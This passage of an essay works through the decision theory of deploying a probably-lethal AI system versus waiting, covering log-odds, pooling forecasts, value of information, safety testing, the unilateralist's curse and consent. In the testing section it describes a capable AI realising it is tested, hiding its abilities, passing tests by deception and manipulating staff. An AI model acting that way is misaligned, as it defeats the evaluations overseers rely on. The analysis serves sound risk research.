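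The standard alternative is the Kelly criterion, which maximises a bankroll's long-run growth by maximising the average of its logarithm. With a 51% chance of winning an even-money bet, it recommends staking 2% of the bankroll. Yudkowsky's analogy treats humanity's odds of survival as the bankroll and each project as a bet that may multiply them. He listed three conditions for the analogy to work: people must expect more chances to multiply the odds later, they must not expect chances to add a large amount of probability at once, and the process must go on long enough to reach diminishing returns. He wrote that people should aim for absolute probability in the long run, and should pursue bits of log-odds only while they are in "the curve's basement".

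The analogy does work in some cases. Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1,000, and somebody proposes a gamble that is equally likely to triple them or reduce them to zero. On average, the gamble raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.15%. But if later work will multiply whatever odds remain by 10,000, the chance of survival is 91% without the gamble and 48% with it. Tripling the odds would add little in that case, because the chance of survival can't exceed 100%. If later work will multiply the odds only by 10, taking the gamble is better, because it gives a 1.5% chance of survival instead of 1%.

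The bankroll argument therefore depends on expecting the probability of survival to rise well above zero, and Taylor noticed that this is a problem for a pessimist. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. If they expect to keep gaining log-odds until survival is likely, they should already think it is likely. In the example, the person whose later work will multiply the odds by 10,000 has a 91% chance of survival now, not 0.1%. A developer who puts *w* at 1% after counting everything that may happen later has already concluded that such a large gain is improbable.

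Taylor still thought that log-odds could be a useful guide to finding a plan. She compared them to the number of violated constraints, which a computer program can reduce step by step to reach a solution, even though only a complete solution is useful. Researchers likewise reward game-playing AIs for clearing levels, although they want an AI that finishes the game. Log-odds are an accurate guide for small improvements to a shared baseline *p*, where a small gain of *b* bits raises the probability by about 0.69 × *p*(1 − *p*) × *b*. Projects with small effects will therefore rank in nearly the same order on either scale.

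Deploying an AI that will probably kill everyone is a large, one-time bet, not a small improvement. If the system fails, nobody is left to bet again, and if its pivotal act succeeds, the danger is over. A participant in the discussion of *Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be algorithmic* thought that Kelly betting should turn into ordinary maximisation of expected utility when there is only one round. Another participant pointed out that the Kelly criterion doesn't violate the axioms. This doesn't justify using expected log-odds, because a Kelly bettor takes the logarithm of an outcome (money), not of a probability.

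The gambling analogy supports the opposite choice from averaging log-odds. A gambler protecting a bankroll avoids ruin and keeps some money for later bets, which seems to favour waiting. But when the developer is uncertain about *w*, averaging log-odds counts that uncertainty against waiting and favours a deployment with a known 97% chance of ruin. The developer should include the later opportunities that make waiting attractive in *w*, then simply compare *w* with *d*.

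Yudkowsky's reply is therefore a reasonable defence of his advice to researchers, most of whom will have many small projects to choose from. It doesn't justify using expected log-odds to decide on a one-time, irreversible deployment, and he didn't claim it did.

### Combining several people's estimates

Averaging log-odds is often reasonable in one situation, when combining estimates from different people. If the developer asks two advisers for the chance of surviving by waiting, and one answers 0.1% and the other 9.9%, averaging the probabilities gives 5%. Averaging the log-odds, which statisticians call pooling the odds, gives 1%. These are the same numbers as before and lead to the same opposite verdicts, but with two advisers the mean probability is not automatically correct.

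When the developer is unsure which of two hypotheses is true, the laws of probability require it to use the mean of the survival probabilities under each, but no such law determines how to combine estimates from two advisers. Each adviser's estimate is already an overall probability, based on evidence the other may not have, and the developer wants to know what someone with all of that evidence would believe.

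Pooling the odds is useful here because the developer gets the same result whether the advisers' estimates are updated before or after they are combined. Suppose both advisers learn something that multiplies the odds of survival by four. Both log-odds rise by two bits, and so does their average. When the developer averages probabilities instead, the order changes the result. Updating the combined 5% gives about 17%, while updating the two estimates separately and then averaging them gives about 15%.

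Pooling also has a serious weakness, because a single extreme estimate can overwhelm the others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, for example, the concerned group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The average is about 13%, but pooling the odds gives 1.8%. If the sceptics had said one in a million, the average would have stayed near 13%, but the pooled figure would have dropped to about 0.06%. People who give tiny probabilities often can't tell one from another, so a developer should be wary of letting their estimates have that much influence.

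The choice of method should depend on why the advisers disagree. Pooling the odds is defensible if both have studied the same question and they differ because each has partial evidence and makes errors of judgement. But suppose they disagree only about whether governments are secretly close to a treaty, and the developer thinks each is equally likely to be right. Each figure is then the chance of survival under one of two equally likely hypotheses, so the developer's *w* is their average, 5%, and the 3% long shot is worse than waiting.

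## How should one choose when the baseline is known only to within a factor of ten?

A developer who has combined every available estimate correctly may still not know whether baseline survival (*w*) is 1% or 10%. Suppose it has 80% credence in 1% and 20% in 10%. The mean is 2.8%, so a long shot with a 3% chance of success (*d*) beats waiting by 0.2 percentage points. If the developer had to choose immediately and trusted these numbers, it should deploy. Most people would hesitate to risk everyone's life for so small an advantage, but most ways of acting on that hesitation lower the chance of survival if *w* is 1%.

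### Learning more before choosing

If the developer could find out *w* first, it would deploy on learning that the figure was 1% and wait on learning that it was 10%. Humanity's chance of survival would then be

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.4%

This is 1.4 percentage points better than deploying at once, a gain that decision theorists call the value of information. It equals 112 million lives in expectation, seven times what the developer gains by deploying instead of waiting if it does no further study.

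The study takes time, and a catastrophe may happen before it is finished. Since 68% of 4.4% is 3%, the study is worth doing if the risk of a catastrophe during the delay is below about 32%. The risk reaches that level after almost four years at a hazard of 0.1 a year, and in less than five months at a hazard of 1 a year.

This limit is stricter than it needs to be, because *w* already includes the danger of waiting. If the study finds that *w* is 10%, the developer has lost nothing by waiting for it. The delay does harm only if *w* is 1%, because the developer then deploys later than it could have. The study is therefore worth doing unless the delay removes more than 58% of the deployment's chance of success, which takes about ten months at a hazard of 1.

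The value of the answer depends on how sure the developer is already.

| Credence that *w* is 1%, not 10% | Best choice now | Survival if the developer chooses now | Survival if it learns *w* first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wait | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| 80% | Deploy | 3% | 4.4% |
| 95% | Deploy | 3% | 3.35% |
| 99% | Deploy | 3% | 3.07% |

Learning *w* helps most when the credence is near the break-even value of 78%. The developer in the top row should be waiting anyway, so studying *w* adds no delay. If *d* were 20%, learning *w* would not help, because deploying would be better whether the baseline was 1% or 10%.

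No real study would give a certain answer. Suppose a study reports a baseline of either 1% or 10%, and is equally likely to be right whichever is true. If it is right 80% of the time, a developer who follows its finding gives humanity a 3.8% chance of survival. If it is right 60% of the time, that chance is 3.2%. A study that is right no more than 53% of the time is useless, because neither finding would move the developer's credence past the break-even point.

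It is doubtful that anyone could do this well, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no question likely to settle much of the dispute over AI risk by 2030. But some parts of *w* are easier to study than the difficulty of alignment. For example, a developer might learn within weeks that its closest rival is a year behind, or that two governments have begun serious talks.

Study can also become an excuse for never deciding. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not yet". He adds that delay could continue even without weakness of will, if the people in charge were always healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but not where one developer or an international body controls the timing. A developer could guard against endless delay by writing down beforehand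 which findings would make it deploy.

### Testing the system

The developer can also learn about *d*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models a decision-maker who has a powerful system but does not know how dangerous it is. The risk of catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decision-maker at first treats all seven as equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

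The first test comes when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the decision-maker's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. One result therefore does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but repeated failures soon show that a system is terrible. The decision-maker chooses whether to launch or continue about every 18 days.

Bostrom calculated that the best policy for responding to test results did better than the best fixed launch date without tests. The launch came early when the system kept passing and late when it kept failing, so the average launch was sooner in some scenarios and safer in others. The improvements look small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. He measures them in discounted, quality-adjusted years of life for people now alive, not in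 humanity's chance of survival.

The tests can't make the decision-maker's prospects worse, because testing carries no penalty in this set-up and a decision-maker who interprets the tests correctly could always ignore them. The model's contribution is a way to calculate how much a given kind of test is worth and how long to keep testing.

A pessimist would start from a much higher risk than Bostrom's average of 50%. Suppose the developer is 96% sure that its system has a 1% chance of success and gives the other 4% to a chance of 51%, which makes *d* 3%. It then runs one test that the system passes with a probability equal to its chance of success. A pass, which has a 3% probability, raises *d* to 35%. A failure lowers it to 2%. With *w* at 2.8%, the developer should deploy after a pass and wait after a failure, giving humanity a chance of

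0.03 × 35% + 0.97 × 2.8% = 3.8%

This is almost a point better than deploying untested, even though the system will almost certainly fail and the developer will end up waiting.

The calculation assumes that a dangerous system is no more likely to pass the tests than to spare humanity. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives several reasons to doubt that present tests are this good. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a system will meet in use. A capable system may realise that it is being tested and hide its abilities or intentions, so the results can be trusted only if the system is already known not to deceive. Testing also requires running the system, which could then manipulate the staff before they have checked whether it is able to.

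Suppose the more dangerous kind of system in the example can pass the test by deception one time in five. A pass now raises *d* only to about 5.8%. A developer who ignores this possibility will think *d* is 35% and deploy even if *w* is 10%, cutting humanity's chance of survival from 10% to 5.8%.

The people in charge must also be willing and able to act on the results, which Bostrom calls crucial. Yudkowsky expects that they won't act. He imagines a researcher reporting a sign that a system may be planning to deceive its operators, and managers going ahead because the sign isn't conclusive and their rivals are close behind. In the example above, a project that would launch even after a failed test has a 3% chance of success overall, the same as if it had never run the test.

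### When several developers could launch

A careful developer may not be the only one making this calculation. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each judges the action's value with some error. If each acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. They call the resulting excess of harmful actions the unilateralist's curse. If *p* is the probability that one member wrongly favours the action, and the *N* members make independent errors, the probability that at least one does so is

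1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose humanity's chance of survival if nobody deploys, *w*, is really 5%, and each of five developers has a system with a 3% chance of success, *d*. They all know *d*, but each estimates *w* independently and is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction. None of them is biased or selfish. Each has a 32% chance of putting *w* below 3% and deploying wrongly, so the chance that at least one does is 86%. If the first launch determines the outcome, humanity's chance of survival falls from 5% to about 3.3%.

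The effect resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the overestimates come from different decision-makers rather than from one developer's list of plans. Selfishness would make the effect worse. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than is best for humanity, and worried that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger.

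Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case that resembles the reasoning behind a long shot. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he told colleagues and set Britain's atomic bomb project in motion. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

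Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy for the curse. Members of the group can share their evidence and reasoning, although this may be slow or dangerous, and people often still disagree afterwards. Each member can also correct for the curse privately, by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one of the paper's examples, this means acting only if the estimated value is well above zero, and the threshold nearly doubles when the group grows from two to four. Or members can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by obeying existing institutions, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go.

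The next table applies some of these remedies to the five developers. Deploying is a mistake in the left-hand column and the better choice in the right-hand column.

| How the five decide | Chance of deploying if *w* is 5% | Chance of deploying if *w* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 86% | Over 99% |
| Each deploys only if its estimate of *w* is below 1% | 31% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 19% | 97% |
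| They average their estimates on a log scale | 15% | 99% |
| Any one of them can veto | 0.3% | 42% |

The stricter threshold, the vote and the average prevent most of the mistakes, with very little loss if *w* is 1%, because five chances to deploy are more than enough when deploying is right. Only a developer that is actually alone loses much by using the stricter threshold. If *w* is 1%, such a developer would deploy 84% of the time using its own estimate but only 50% of the time using the stricter threshold. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, likewise argues that the curse does not afflict all agents as such.

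These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If the developers have all read the same papers and share the same mistaken pessimism, they behave more like a single developer. The curse is then weaker, but voting and averaging also correct less of the error.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, which is often untrue of launching an AI system. A developer may be right that its own system is safer than its rivals' systems, and their refusals to launch would not be evidence against that. But each rival may believe the same about its own system.

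It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have gained the ability but thought the project too harmful to pursue. For AI, such a vote would exclude everyone who declined to found or join a company because of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility of excluding a member who would vote but ignore the result.

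### When deference blocks the right action

The veto in the last row of the table creates the opposite problem. If *w* is 1% and one cautious developer can stop the others, they will wrongly wait 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the UN Security Council veto as an example.

They also admit that deference might have done harm in the past. Presumably few of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would have voted for him to leak them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, gives this point much more weight. It lists people who did good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. It argues that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment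 already suppress too much independent action, so adding a principle of conformity would mostly slow progress.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that even if the curse has done good by offsetting excessive deference, it remains a real bias. The historical record is also a poor guide to a long shot, because people could learn from most past mistakes but no one would be left to learn from a failed deployment. Petrov's example supports independent restraint, since he helped to prevent a launch. Even according to the post, some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution.

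Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a way to tell the cases apart. He thinks society often manages the curse without anyone having to reason about it. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. He says extra caution is needed for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. Launching an AI with a 97% chance of killing everyone calls for that caution because no later stage of testing could catch the danger.

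### Requiring a margin

A developer might instead deploy only if *d* exceeds the highest plausible value of *w*. If the baseline could be either 1% or 10%, this rules out any long shot with a success chance of 10% or less. The table compares this rule with the alternatives for the 3% long shot, using the original 80% credence that the baseline is 1%.

| Approach | Survival if *w* is 1% | Survival if *w* is 10% | Average |
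|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, because *d* exceeds the mean of *w* | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Learn *w* first, at no cost | 3% | 10% | 4.4% |
| Learn *w* first, losing 32% of *d* if it deploys | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Follow a majority vote of five | 2.9% | 9.9% | 4.3% |
| Deploy only if *d* exceeds 10% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |

If *w* is 1%, applying the margin means giving up two thirds of humanity's chance of survival. Averaged over both baselines, the loss is only 0.2 percentage points, because the case for deploying was so weak. The loss is much larger for a long shot that falls just short of the margin. Rejecting a 9% chance of success would lose 6.2 points on average, and 8 points if *w* is 1%.

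For a single decision with honest estimates, the margin is hard to justify because adding it counts the same doubts twice. The mean already gives the 10% baseline its proper weight, and a developer who has discounted *d* for overoptimism has already allowed for that error.

Developers do not always estimate honestly, though. In this example, the case for deploying disappears if credence in the 1% baseline falls from 80% to 77%. A developer who badly wanted to launch could raise its credence by three points without noticing that it was cheating. Outsiders could more easily check whether *d* was above 10% than whether the developer had calculated a mean in good faith, although a developer could still inflate *d*.

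### Refusing on principle

Yudkowsky rejects desperate schemes partly on ethical grounds. He writes that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure", meaning that he won't break moral rules for a plan that probably won't save the world. He allows that there might be something to argue about if the world really would be saved. His position clearly rules out a long shot with a 97% chance of failure, whatever *w* is.

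His reasons are mostly about consequences. He thinks people who propose such schemes see the intended benefit and overlook other effects, like someone who wants to rob a bank for the poor and forgets what happens to a society where people do that. If he is right, the true *d* of a scheme that breaks moral rules is usually lower than its inventor believes. Suppose each scheme that appears to have a 3% chance either has that chance or is worthless, and nobody can tell which. If more than two thirds are worthless, refusing them all saves more lives than judging case by case, even when *w* is 1%.

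If the 3% estimate is correct, refusing to deploy lowers the chance of survival by two percentage points. Someone could accept that loss and still refuse because they believe killing people is worse than failing to save them. A developer who deploys has a 97% chance of killing everyone itself, whereas if it waits and a rival's AI kills everyone, the rival is responsible. The simple rule ignores this difference. Refusing on these grounds becomes harder to defend as the chance of success rises. With a *d* of 60% and a *w* of 1%, it would lower the chance of survival by 59 points.

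Häggström objects to risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He notes that the driver at least asks the passengers, while the head of an AI company has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives are at stake.

Häggström also discusses computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new system, because the risks add up. At 2% each, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The limit also can't be applied directly to a long shot with a 97% risk, because someone who puts *w* at 1% thinks people face a 99% risk if the developer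 holds back. Aaronson was not choosing between two such dangers.

Häggström calls for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where the risk from AI is a central issue, and he says nothing of the kind exists today. He doesn't think every individual should have to consent, as a patient must before an operation. That would give each of eight billion people a veto, and no large project could go ahead. Until such consent exists, he puts the burden on developers to show before deployment that the risk is small, a standard no long shot could meet.

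If *w* really is 1%, how much is lost by delaying to seek consent depends on the hazard rate. At a hazard of 0.1 a year, a year spent asking lowers the 3% chance to 2.7%. At a hazard of 1 a year, it lowers the chance to 1.1%, barely above *w*. Asking would also reveal the plan, which could frighten rivals into hurrying, as Critch feared.

But governments might also stop the race if the public learned that a developer sees a 97% risk of death as the better option. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority in Western countries wants to slow down. Raising the chance of a lasting halt by even a few percentage points could make waiting better than the 3% long shot.
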